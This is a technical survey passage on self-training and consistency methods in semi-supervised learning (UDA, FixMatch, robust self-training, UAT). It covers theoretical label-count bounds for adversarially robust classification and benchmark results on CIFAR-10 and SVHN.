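Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, argued that the noise and small shifts used in earlier methods changed the inputs too little. For text, their method, UDA, translates sentences into French and back. For images, it applies randomly chosen operations from an image-editing library, such as rotations and changes of colour or contrast, which can change an image a great deal without changing what it shows. The network is trained to match its own prediction on a lightly cropped or flipped copy of the same image. This target is computed with a fixed copy of the parameters, so no gradient passes through it. UDA also shifts the target's probability towards the most likely classes and ignores images for which the network's prediction has low confidence.

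On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, UDA raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78% when 10% of the images had labels. With all the labels and 1.3 million extra unlabelled images, the gain was only 0.6 percentage points.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, reduced the growing list of components to a few. FixMatch first computes class probabilities *q* on a weakly altered copy of an unlabelled image, which it has only flipped or shifted. If the highest probability reaches a threshold τ, the corresponding class *q̂* becomes the pseudo-label for a strongly altered copy 𝒜(*u*) of the same image *u*. Otherwise the image contributes nothing at that step. The loss per unlabelled image is

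$$\mathbb{1}\big(\max q\ge\tau\big)\cdot\big(-\log p(\hat q\mid\mathcal{A}(u))\big)$$

The first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. No gradient passes through the pseudo-label. The threshold also serves the same purpose as Laine and Aila's slowly rising weight, because few predictions are confident enough to pass it early in training.

Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold on CIFAR-10 with one set of 250 labelled images:

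| Threshold τ | Unlabelled images kept at the end | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

FixMatch used a confidence threshold of 0.95 for these benchmarks and concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The differences among the highest thresholds are small enough that they could be due to chance. Even at 0.95, about one in 29 accepted pseudo-labels was wrong, because a threshold can only exclude mistakes the network is unsure about.

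The difference between weak and strong alterations was essential. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from always giving the same answer. When they computed the pseudo-labels on strongly altered copies, training broke down early. Neither the threshold nor the fixed target was enough by itself to prevent collapse.

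A further safeguard, distribution alignment, corrects imbalances in the network's predictions across classes. It multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share of the labelled data, divides by the network's recent average prediction for that class, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the network starts labelling every image "cat", this lowers the probability of "cat". On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, distribution alignment cut FixMatch's error with 400 labels from 49.95% to 40.14%.

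With very few labels, the choice of images to label matters enormously. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class. When they picked the most typical images, the median accuracy was 78%. With the least typical ones, the network never got beyond 10%. (They could rank the images this way only because earlier networks had been trained on all the labels, so it isn't a practical way of choosing them.)

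### Controlled comparisons

Comparing error rates across these papers is risky because the networks and training procedures differ. Oliver, Odena and colleagues rebuilt several widely used methods in one code base and tested them under common conditions in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). They found that papers often under-reported how well a network does with the labelled data alone, which makes the benefit of unlabelled data look larger than it is. Virtual adversarial training did well in their tests, according to *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019).

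The baselines for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels show how much this matters. Laine and Aila reported an error of 34.85% without unlabelled data, and Tarvainen and Valpola 20.66% with a similar network. Sohn and colleagues got 12.74% from labelled images alone by altering them strongly, which nearly matches the Π-model's original 12.36%. They also reran the older methods in their own code:

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Error, 250 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
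|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, strongly altered | 39.12% | 12.74% |
| Pseudo-labels only | 49.78% | 16.09% |
| Π-model | 54.26% | 14.01% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 36.03% | – |
| Mean Teacher | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| UDA | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| FixMatch | 5.07% | 4.26% |

With 250 labels, pseudo-labels alone and the Π-model did worse than the network that never saw an unlabelled image, though that network was trained with stronger alterations. Combining strong alterations with unlabelled images produced the big improvement. UDA's error rate of 8.82% is well above the 5.43% that Xie and colleagues had reported for the same number of labels.

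Oliver and colleagues also warned that performance can fall substantially when the unlabelled pool contains images from outside the labelled distribution, such as images of other classes. A pseudo-label must be one of the known classes, so a picture of a lorry in a pool meant for animals will always be labelled wrongly. Xie and colleagues recommend filtering an outside pool by keeping the images that an existing classifier assigns to each class with the most confidence.

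Unlabelled images from outside the labelled classes do not always hurt accuracy, however. Laine and Aila added 500,000 random web images to CIFAR-100, most of which belonged to none of its hundred classes, and the error of temporal ensembling fell from 26.30% to 23.62%. Restricting the extra images to matching classes did not reduce the error further. But they used all 50,000 labels and a consistency loss that doesn't require assigning any image to a single class, so the result is weak evidence about methods that pseudo-label a pool using only a few hundred labels.

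### When agreement corrects wrong labels

None of these results explains why agreement should lead to correct answers. Xie and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They treat every possible image as a point and link two points if a permitted alteration turns one image into the other. If alterations never change the true class, all the images in a connected group share a label, so one human label per group is enough for a learner that spreads it perfectly to the rest of the group.

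If group *i* contains a share *P*ᵢ of all inputs and people label *m* inputs at random, the probability that a new input falls in a group without any label is

$$\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m$$

If 40 labelled images are drawn at random from ten equal groups, the chance that a given group has no label is 1.5%. If weaker alterations leave the same images in a hundred equal groups, the chance is 67%. Strong alterations join groups together, so fewer labels are needed to cover them.

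This argument starts from correct human labels, whereas self-training starts from pseudo-labels, some of which are wrong. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) deal with that case by assuming expansion, which means roughly that any small enough part of a class has many neighbours in the rest of the class.

Two images are neighbours if a permitted alteration turns one into the other, and neighbours are assumed always to share their true class. Expansion with a factor *c* > 1 means that any part of a class, up to half of it, becomes at least *c* times as large when all its neighbours are added.

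Now suppose a classifier is wrong on a share *e* of the class, where *e* is at most one half. By expansion, images amounting to at least (*c* − 1)*e* of the class lie outside this wrong part but next to it. The classifier is right on them and wrong on one of their neighbours, so its answer changes under a permitted alteration. If *u* is the share of the class on which that happens, then *u* ≥ (*c* − 1)*e*, and

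$$e \le \frac{u}{c-1}$$

For *c* = 1.5 and *u* = 1%, the error in the class is at most 2%. Co-training obtained this kind of upper bound by assuming independent views, but here it holds for an image and its altered copy, which are far from independent.

The same reasoning shows how wrong pseudo-labels get corrected. Suppose 20% of the pseudo-labels in a class are wrong, and a network is trained to fit them as closely as possible while always giving neighbouring images the same label. It must give the whole class one label, because any smaller group with its own label would have neighbours outside it with a different one. The correct label contradicts 20% of the pseudo-labels and any other label contradicts at least 80%, so the best fit labels the entire class correctly, including the images whose pseudo-labels were wrong.

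Wei and colleagues prove that real networks, which are trained on a finite pool of unlabelled images, can reach high accuracy on the true labels in this way. The number of images needed is polynomial in the network's margin, which measures how decisively it separates the classes, and in how quickly its output can change with the input. It is harder to establish whether natural images expand. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), Wei and colleagues checked this assumption with a generative adversarial network, which produces artificial images, so the check is only indirect evidence about photographs.

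The argument breaks down in several situations:

- **Part of a class is cut off.** If no chain of alterations connects cats in an odd pose to other cats, a network can call all of them dogs and pay no consistency loss.
- **The connection is thin.** With *c* = 1.02, the same 1% of unstable images allows an error of up to 50%.
- **Alterations cross between classes.** Agreement then spreads a label to images that should have a different one.
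- **Most of a class starts out wrong.** The network that fits the pseudo-labels best is then likely to be wrong on all of it.

Adversarial training keeps its perturbations small so that they don't change an image's label, but two photographs in a pool almost never lie within 8 steps of each other on every pixel. Any chain of such small changes from one to the other has to pass through images that the pool doesn't contain. Small perturbations also did badly at spreading labels in practice. When Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong alterations with virtual adversarial perturbations and lowered the threshold to 0.5, the error with 250 labels rose from 5.07% to 32.26%.

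## 2018–2022: proofs about how many labels robustness needs

The expansion argument hardly applies to perturbations as small as those in adversarial training. Most proofs that unlabelled inputs can help there instead assume that each class is a round cloud of points. Photographs aren't distributed this way, but the assumption makes it possible to calculate how many examples and how many labels a learner needs.

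### Two clouds of points

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed that an adversarially trained network could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, however, its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a standard accuracy of about 87%. They suspected that CIFAR-10 was large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness, and they looked for a case simple enough to prove that this can happen.

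In their Gaussian model, an input is a list of *d* numbers. A coin toss decides the label *y*, which is +1 or −1. The input is then

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}$$

where μ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independently in every coordinate. Positive inputs form a cloud around μ and negative inputs a cloud around −μ. The length of μ is √*d*, so a typical coordinate of μ has a size of about 1. An attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to ε.

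Carmon and colleagues set the noise to σ = (*n*₀*d*)^¼, which makes *n*₀ labelled examples just enough for useful standard accuracy. In an example with *d* = 10¹⁰, *n*₀ = 10 and ε = 0.25, the noise in each coordinate is about 562 times the typical signal, so a classifier has to add up very weak evidence from a huge number of coordinates.

A linear classifier does this by choosing a direction *w* and answering with the sign of the weighted sum *w*ᵀ*x*. As with the weighted sum of pixels, the worst attack shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that counts against the correct answer. The robust error is at most

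$$Q\left(\frac{\mu^{\top}w}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. The first term is the classifier's margin, the distance between its average score and the wrong answer, measured in standard deviations. The second is the most that an attack can take away from it.

With *w* = μ, the margin is 178 standard deviations and the attack removes at most 44 of them. So an almost perfectly robust classifier exists, and the only difficulty is finding its direction.

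The obvious way to look for it is to multiply each labelled input by its label and take the average. The signal μ is the same in every term and survives, while the noise shrinks. With *n* labelled examples, the margin comes to about

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{d}}+\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{-1/2}$$

For ten examples, this is one standard deviation. The classifier gets about 16% of unaltered inputs wrong, which is respectable, but an attack worth tens of standard deviations overwhelms it. As long as *n* isn't too large, the margin is roughly √(*n*/*n*₀), and it has to exceed ε√*d*/σ, which equals ε(*d*/*n*₀)^¼. Squaring both sides gives the number of examples at which robustness comes within reach:

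$$n \approx n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

That is about 20,000 in the example. Carmon and colleagues prove that four times as many, about 79,000, reduce the robust error to 0.1% or less.

### Why a better algorithm doesn't help much

Averaging is a crude method, and one might hope that a cleverer one would need far fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every learner, whatever its computing power and whatever kind of classifier it produces. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, if

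$$n \le n_0\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\ln d}$$

then the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/*d*). A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of one half, so the learner has achieved practically nothing. In the example, the limit is about 107 labelled examples.

The proof works by making the two classes look the same.

1. Draw μ at random from a standard Gaussian, and give the learner *n* labelled examples.
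2. Given those examples, work out where the next input is likely to fall. If it is positive, it comes from a Gaussian cloud with some centre *z̄*. If it is negative, it comes from an identical cloud centred on −*z̄*.
3. With few examples, the learner knows little about μ, so every coordinate of *z̄* is close to zero. With 107 examples a typical coordinate is about 0.02, and even the largest of the ten billion is very unlikely to reach 0.25.
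4. The attacker can therefore subtract *z̄* from every positive input and add it to every negative one without exceeding ε. Both clouds now have their centre at zero, and nothing distinguishes them.

The attacker needs to know the training examples but not the classifier, and the same perturbation for each class works against every learner. The log *d* in the bound comes from step 3, because the perturbation's largest coordinate, not just a typical one, has to stay within ε.

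The bound is an average over random choices of μ, so it shows that every learner fails for some μ. A learner could still succeed for a particular μ if it happened to start with the right guess. The bound also leaves a wide range of label counts undecided. For example, it doesn't settle whether some method could succeed with 1,000 labelled examples.

### Ten labels and a large pool

The lower bound counts examples that come with labels. Carmon and colleagues asked whether the extra examples need them, and proved that they don't. Their procedure is self-training, with averaging as the learning method in both rounds:

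1. Average the *n*₀ labelled inputs, each multiplied by its label, to get a first direction *w*₁.
2. Use *w*₁ to pseudo-label the unlabelled pool.
3. Average the pool inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, to get the final direction *w*₂.

Their Theorem 2 guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% if the number *ñ* of unlabelled inputs satisfies

$$\tilde n \ge n_0\cdot 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

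To see why, write each pool input as its true label times μ, plus noise, and substitute it into step 3:

$$w_2=\gamma\mu+\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i\cdot\text{noise}_i,\qquad \gamma=\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i$$

Here *ỹᵢ* is the pseudo-label and *yᵢ* is the unknown true label. γ measures how well they match. It is 1 if all the pseudo-labels are right, 0 if they are no better than chance, and 0.68 if 16% of them are wrong. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore shrink the signal without changing its direction.

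The noise term is harder to analyse because the pseudo-labels depend on the noise. An input is more likely to get a positive pseudo-label if its noise points along *w*₁. The noise in the other *d* − 1 directions is independent of the pseudo-label, so it averages out as it would with true labels. As the pool grows, *w*₂ turns towards μ, even though the pseudo-labels don't become more accurate.

This result is much better than the general bound on self-training guaranteed. There, a model that fitted its pseudo-labels perfectly reproduced every mistake in them. A linear classifier can't do that, because it can adjust only one direction, and no direction fits millions of scattered mistakes. In the example, about a sixth of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but the final classifier misclassifies at most one in a thousand inputs, even under attack.

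The theorems require ε²√(*d*/*n*₀), here about 1,976, to exceed certain constants whose values the proofs leave open. Assuming that it does, the results for the example are:

| Method | Labelled examples | Unlabelled inputs | Expected robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any learner, labels only | 107 or fewer | 0 | about 50% or more |
| Averaging | about 79,000 | 0 | at most 0.1% |
| Self-training | 10 | about 5.7 million | at most 0.1% |

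How much self-training reduces the number of labels needed depends on the comparison. It needs 7,900 times fewer labels than the guarantee for averaging requires. The proven reduction is just over tenfold compared with the best possible learner that uses only labels.

The proof requires 72 times as many inputs, mostly because its bounds are cautious. Carmon and colleagues allow the first classifier an error of up to one third, which makes γ at least one third on average, and then halve this to one sixth in case γ falls below its average by chance. With the signal reduced to a sixth, the noise must also be reduced to a sixth, which takes 6² = 36 times as many inputs. They also allow the squared length of the noise to be twice its expected value, which doubles the factor to 72.

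A direct calculation gives a lower requirement. With γ = 0.68, the number of inputs has to grow by a factor of 1/0.68², or about 2.16, so roughly 170,000 unlabelled inputs and ten labels should match 79,000 labelled examples. In this model, making up for each missing label takes about one additional input.

### When most of the pool is irrelevant

A pool collected from the web will contain inputs that belong to neither class. Carmon and colleagues model these as noise centred at zero, and let α be the share of the pool that is relevant. Irrelevant inputs add no signal to *w*₂, so its signal is multiplied by α, but they add as much noise as relevant ones. Compared with a pool of only relevant inputs, the total pool therefore has to grow by a factor of 1/α², and the number of relevant inputs in it by a factor of 1/α.

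If a tenth of the pool is relevant, the guarantee in the example requires 569 million inputs, of which 57 million are relevant. If the relevant inputs could be picked out beforehand, 5.7 million of them would be enough. Carmon and colleagues also prove that their self-training procedure cannot avoid this 1/α² growth in general. For some μ, it does about as badly as guessing when the pool is smaller than a fixed multiple of ε²√(*n*₀*d*)/α². The proof doesn't cover methods that filter the pool, which could need fewer inputs.

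Pure noise is also a fairly harmless kind of irrelevant data, because it doesn't bias the classifier in any particular direction, whereas mislabelled images of lorries in a pool meant for animals might.

### Other theorems from 2019

Uesato and colleagues analysed nearly the same procedure in the same model and needed only one label. With that label and at least *c*ε²√*d* unlabelled inputs, where *c* is a fixed constant, the robust error is at most 1% with high probability. This number of unlabelled inputs matches the number of labelled examples in Schmidt and colleagues' upper bound, up to a constant factor.

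Needing only one label is less impressive than it sounds, because they assume less noise. Their σ is at most *d*^¼/32, whereas Carmon and colleagues have σ = *d*^¼ when *n*₀ = 1. At σ = *d*^¼/32 and for large *d*, one labelled example gives a margin of about 1,000 standard deviations, so practically all the pseudo-labels are right. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues is therefore more informative about self-training with mistaken pseudo-labels.

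Zhai and colleagues found the line on which μ lies without using pseudo-labels. For a direction *v* of length 1, the average of (*v*ᵀ*x*)² over the two clouds is σ² + (*v*ᵀμ)², which doesn't depend on the labels because squaring removes the sign. This average is largest when *v* points along μ or directly away from it. The line therefore follows the first principal component of the unlabelled inputs, the direction in which they spread out most. One labelled example then determines which end of the line is positive.

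The method uses unlabelled inputs to find the boundary, and uses the label only to decide which class is on each side. The theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 1% for ε up to one half, but it requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to *d* rather than √*d*. For *d* = 10¹⁰, the difference is a factor of 100,000, ignoring constants. In practice, the method may well need fewer inputs than the theorem requires.

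In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the data form Gaussian clouds and, with it, any count of the labels needed. Their attacker has a limit on how far it can shift the whole distribution of inputs, so it can move some inputs a long way and leave others alone. Minimising the loss against such an attacker is called distributionally robust optimisation.

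An unlabelled input has no single loss, so they compute the worst-case loss *q_y* that it would have under each possible label *y*, and combine the results for all *K* classes:

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_y e^{\lambda q_y}\Big)$$

The setting λ controls how far to trust the model. Suppose there are two classes, with losses of 0.2 and 2.0. A very negative λ gives 0.2, which amounts to accepting the label with the lower loss, as in self-training. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the average, 1.1. A very large positive λ gives 2.0, as if the label with the higher loss were always the true one.

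They prove that the true worst-case loss is at most the training loss plus terms that shrink as the dataset grows, provided that the labelled share of the data reaches a "minimum supervision ratio". This ratio is low when an input's position reveals a lot about its label and the available models can exploit this. When neither is true, the ratio can approach 1 unless the learner raises λ. Raising λ to its pessimistic extreme reduces the required share of labels to zero, but it also increases the training loss, and a very high bound on the loss is of little use. The theorem covers far more cases than the Gaussian ones, but the ratio depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so it can't be used to calculate how many labels are needed in practice.

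### No assumption about the data

In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) study how many labels robust learning needs without assuming anything about the input distribution. They consider binary classification with any class of classifiers and any perturbation sets, provided each set contains its original input. At first they also assume that some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

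The number of labels that ordinary learning requires depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of labels. For robust learning, Attias and colleagues use two variants:

- **VC_U** is the largest number of inputs for which every combination is possible when each label has to hold throughout the input's perturbation set.
- **RS_U** counts pairs of inputs whose perturbation sets overlap. For each pair, the class must be able to make one member robustly positive or the other robustly negative, in every combination across the pairs.

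VC_U is never larger than RS_U, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. An invented example with 1,000 pairs of points illustrates the difference. Each pair has a left point, a right point and a midpoint between them. Every classifier in the class labels all left points positive and all right points negative, and the classifiers differ only at the midpoints. An attacker can move a left or right point to its midpoint, or a midpoint to the left or right point of its pair.

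Labels add no information here because they are already known, so VC_U is 0. If left point 17 occurs in the data, midpoint 17 must be positive, and if right point 17 occurs, it must be negative. (They can't both occur if a perfectly robust classifier exists.) The learner needs inputs from most of the pairs to determine which member of each pair occurs, so RS_U is 1,000.

The theorem generalises this. For a target robust error *e*, learning from labelled examples alone takes at least on the order of RS_U/*e* of them. If the unlabelled pool is as large as the labelled set a supervised method would need, the number of labels needed falls to the order of VC_U/*e*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of inputs, labelled and unlabelled, must still be at least on the order of RS_U/*e*. Attias and colleagues note that no such gap exists in ordinary learning without an attacker, so the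 benefit is specific to robustness.

Their algorithm is a close relative of self-training:

1. Wherever a classifier in the class changes its answer within an input's perturbation set, count its answer on that input as a mistake. This reduces the complexity of the class from the VC dimension to VC_U.
2. Use the labelled examples to find a classifier with an ordinary error of at most *e*/3.
3. Pseudo-label the pool with it.
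4. Run a robust supervised learner on the pseudo-labelled pool.

The perfect classifier disagrees with at most *e*/3 of the pseudo-labels, and the robust learner does at most *e*/3 worse than the perfect classifier. Measuring error against the true labels instead of the pseudo-labels adds at most another *e*/3, so the learner's total error is at most *e*.

Much of this is lost when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the lowest robust error in the class is η, the same algorithm guarantees only 3η + *e*, using on the order of VC_U/*e*² labels. When η is 5%, the guarantee is a little over 15%, but when η is 34%, it is above 100% and therefore meaningless. Guaranteeing η + *e* requires at least on the order of RS_U/*e*² labels, even if the learner knows the distribution of inputs exactly, so unlabelled data can't reduce the requirement below that order. Attias and colleagues also show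 that for some classes, a learner restricted to the order of VC_U labels can't guarantee anything much below 1.5η. They don't determine the best possible factor between 1.5 and 3.

### From the proofs to neural networks

Whether robustness needs more data depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues constructed a second data model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. As in the first model, one example is enough for good standard accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this first needs only one example to be robust. In experiments on real images, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that robustness required on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but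 made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Chen and colleagues proved that a larger training set can widen the gap between how well robust and ordinary models generalise.

The Gaussian lower bound is also too weak to be informative at the size of ordinary benchmarks. With *d* = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 images, and the same *n*₀ and ε as before, it rules out success only for learners with less than one training example. It exceeds the ten labels in the earlier example only when *d* is above about 50 million. A shortage of data may still explain the 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for that is experimental. On SVHN, for instance, Schmidt and colleagues saw standard accuracy level off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

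A more serious difference is that accuracy and robustness coincide in the Gaussian model but not in photographs. In the model, a classifier with a large enough margin is automatically robust, which is why the self-training in Theorem 2 contains no adversarial training. But when Carmon and colleagues trained a network on pseudo-labelled images without an adversarial loss, it reached 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

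Wrong pseudo-labels are also likely to do more harm with a deep network than in the Gaussian model. The Gaussian proof relies on the mistakes being unrelated to almost everything else about the input, and on the classifier being too simple to learn them. A deep network's mistakes cluster on similar images, and the network is flexible enough to fit them.

The theorem of Attias and colleagues applies beyond clouds and linear classifiers, but it assumes a robust learner that comes provably close to the best classifier in the class. Adversarial training of a network offers no such guarantee, and it can only choose from a fixed class, the networks with a given architecture. Attias and colleagues prove that for some classes this restriction alone is enough to make a learner fail. However many labelled and unlabelled inputs the learner gets, there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds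 one eighth with a probability of at least one seventh, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

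## 2019–2020: self-training and adversarial training combined on images

Two of the groups that proved theorems about self-training in the Gaussian model also tried it on images. Carmon and colleagues called their method robust self-training, and Uesato and colleagues called theirs unsupervised adversarial training. The two methods are nearly the same, and both draw on a training loss introduced a few months earlier.

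### TRADES

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues compares the network's answer on an altered image with the true label. TRADES, the loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses the label only on the unaltered image and asks the altered copy to get the same answer as the original. In the form that Carmon and colleagues use, the loss for an image *x* with label *y* is

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x'\in B(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

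The logarithm is the ordinary training loss. The divergence measures how much the worst alteration changes the network's probabilities. It doesn't contain *y*, so it is a consistency loss. It closely resembles the loss in virtual adversarial training, but the search takes ten gradient steps instead of one and limits the change to each pixel separately. The setting β, which is 6 in these experiments, balances accuracy against stability. With β = 0 the training is ordinary, and with a very large β the network gets the lowest loss by giving every image the same answer.

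Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES loss from their split of robust error into standard error and boundary error. Both errors are counts, which don't change smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can't minimise them directly. They replaced both counts with smooth losses and proved, for two-class problems, that the result gives an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. Their entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions.

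### Robust self-training

As outlined earlier, Carmon and colleagues pseudo-label the pool with an ordinarily trained network. They then train a new network from scratch to minimise the robust loss on both sets, with a weight *w* on the pool:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_j L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

The first network gets no adversarial training because it only has to label unaltered images, and robustness would cost it accuracy.

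With TRADES as the robust loss, the pseudo-label *ỹ* appears only in the ordinary loss on the unaltered pool image. The method is therefore self-training plus a consistency loss. The ordinary loss trains the model to predict *ỹ* on the unaltered image, and the consistency loss penalises the model when its predictions on altered copies in the perturbation set differ from its prediction on that image.

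For CIFAR-10, the pool came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through keyword searches on image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of the other images show none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images and trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these". They took the 50,000 images per class on which it was most confident, 500,000 in all. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else. The selection also relied on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, so human labels had shaped the "unlabelled" pool.

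These are the results when an attack may change each pixel by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training with the pool | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training with the pool | 89.7% | 62.5% |

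The TRADES model in the table is a somewhat deeper network. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own network on the labelled images alone with TRADES's settings, its robust accuracy on test images peaked and then fell, while its ordinary accuracy kept rising. Stopping at the peak gave 54.1%, so the pool added about eight points on the same architecture. They saw no such decline when training with the pool. Stronger augmentation of the labelled images did not match the pool's gain. Cutout reached 51.2% and AutoAugment 47.4%, compared with 47.5% for the same training without them.

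SVHN permits a cleaner test of what the labels contribute, because its 531,000 extra images come with labels that an experimenter can hide. With a limit of 4 per pixel, the results were:

| Training on SVHN | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

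Used without their labels, the images provided 10.7 of the 11.1 points. Conditions were favourable, though, because the extra images come from the same source as the rest and are easier to classify, and only 1.6% of their pseudo-labels were wrong.

### Fewer labels and less relevant pools

To see how many labels the method needs, Carmon and colleagues hid most of CIFAR-10's labels and moved those images into the unlabelled pool. With 8,000 labels, robust self-training matched the robust accuracy of TRADES with all 50,000. With 2,000 labels, it was two points behind. Someone who had only 8,000 labels might do a little worse, because the classifier that selected the pool was trained with all 50,000. On the other hand, Carmon and colleagues trained the pseudo-labelling network on the labelled images alone, and a semi-supervised method would probably have made it more accurate.

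They also replaced part of the pool with random images from the full collection. This test used a smaller network, whose robust accuracy without a pool was 52.1%. When about 80% of the pool was relevant, the network performed close to how it did with the original pool. At 50% the gain was still noticeable, and a wholly irrelevant pool brought practically no gain but did no harm. Their Gaussian analysis also predicts only a small loss at 80%.

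Adding more unlabelled images had diminishing returns. A random 100,000 of the 500,000 images gave about half the gain of the full set. With 40,000, robust accuracy was lower than with TRADES and no unlabelled images, probably because the training settings were the same for every set size. The paper warns against extrapolating from these results for the same reason.

### Online and fixed targets

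Uesato and colleagues tried two ways of giving an unlabelled image a target. With fixed targets, an ordinarily trained network assigns a pseudo-label *ŷ* once, and the loss is the worst cross-entropy against it:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)} -\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')$$

This is the loss of Mądry and colleagues with a pseudo-label in place of the true label. It compares the model's prediction on the altered copy directly with the pseudo-label, unlike robust self-training with TRADES.

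The online target is the network's current prediction on the unaltered image, held fixed as in virtual adversarial training, and the loss is the same divergence as in TRADES. A combined version, UAT++, adds the two losses, with a weight of 5 on the online one.

In their main experiment, they kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and used another 32,000 training images as the pool. For SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used a pool of 60,000, with a limit of about 2.5 per pixel. An attack of 20 gradient steps gave these robust accuracies:

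| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Plus the pool without labels (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Plus the pool with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

They report that over 95% of the gain needs no labels, but the rounded figures in the table give 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. Robust accuracy was 51.9% with 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

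The weakest variant, online targets alone, beat training on the labelled CIFAR-10 images by 12.9 points when the unlabelled pool was largest. Fixed targets did significantly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on SVHN. The choice between them made little difference with small pools. UAT++ did better than either.

Online targets also beat an adapted form of virtual adversarial training by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. The main difference was that training with online targets used ten steps to search for the alteration instead of one. Miyato and colleagues had found that one step was enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy benefits from a stronger attack during training.

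When Uesato and colleagues drew the unlabelled images from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. This was still 16 percentage points higher than TRADES trained on only the 4,000 labelled images.

### Stronger attacks

Attacks can miss alterations that fool a network, so all the robust accuracies so far may be too high. Uesato and colleagues also used a stronger attack called MultiTargeted. Instead of just pushing the network away from the right answer, it makes a separate attempt to push it towards each wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts each time. With all the CIFAR-10 labels and pools from Tiny Images, they found:

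| Training | Network depth | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no pool | 34 | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, pool of 100,000 | 34 | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++, pool of 200,000 | 34 | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, pool of 500,000 | 34 | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, pool of 200,000 | 106 | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At a depth of 34, the gain from the pool of 200,000 shrinks from 5.07 points to 0.77 under the stronger attack. The record score of 56.30% came from a network three times as deep, but no network of that depth trained on labels alone is available for comparison. This table is therefore much weaker evidence that unlabelled data helps than the 4,000-label experiment, although benefiting from a large pool may require deeper networks.

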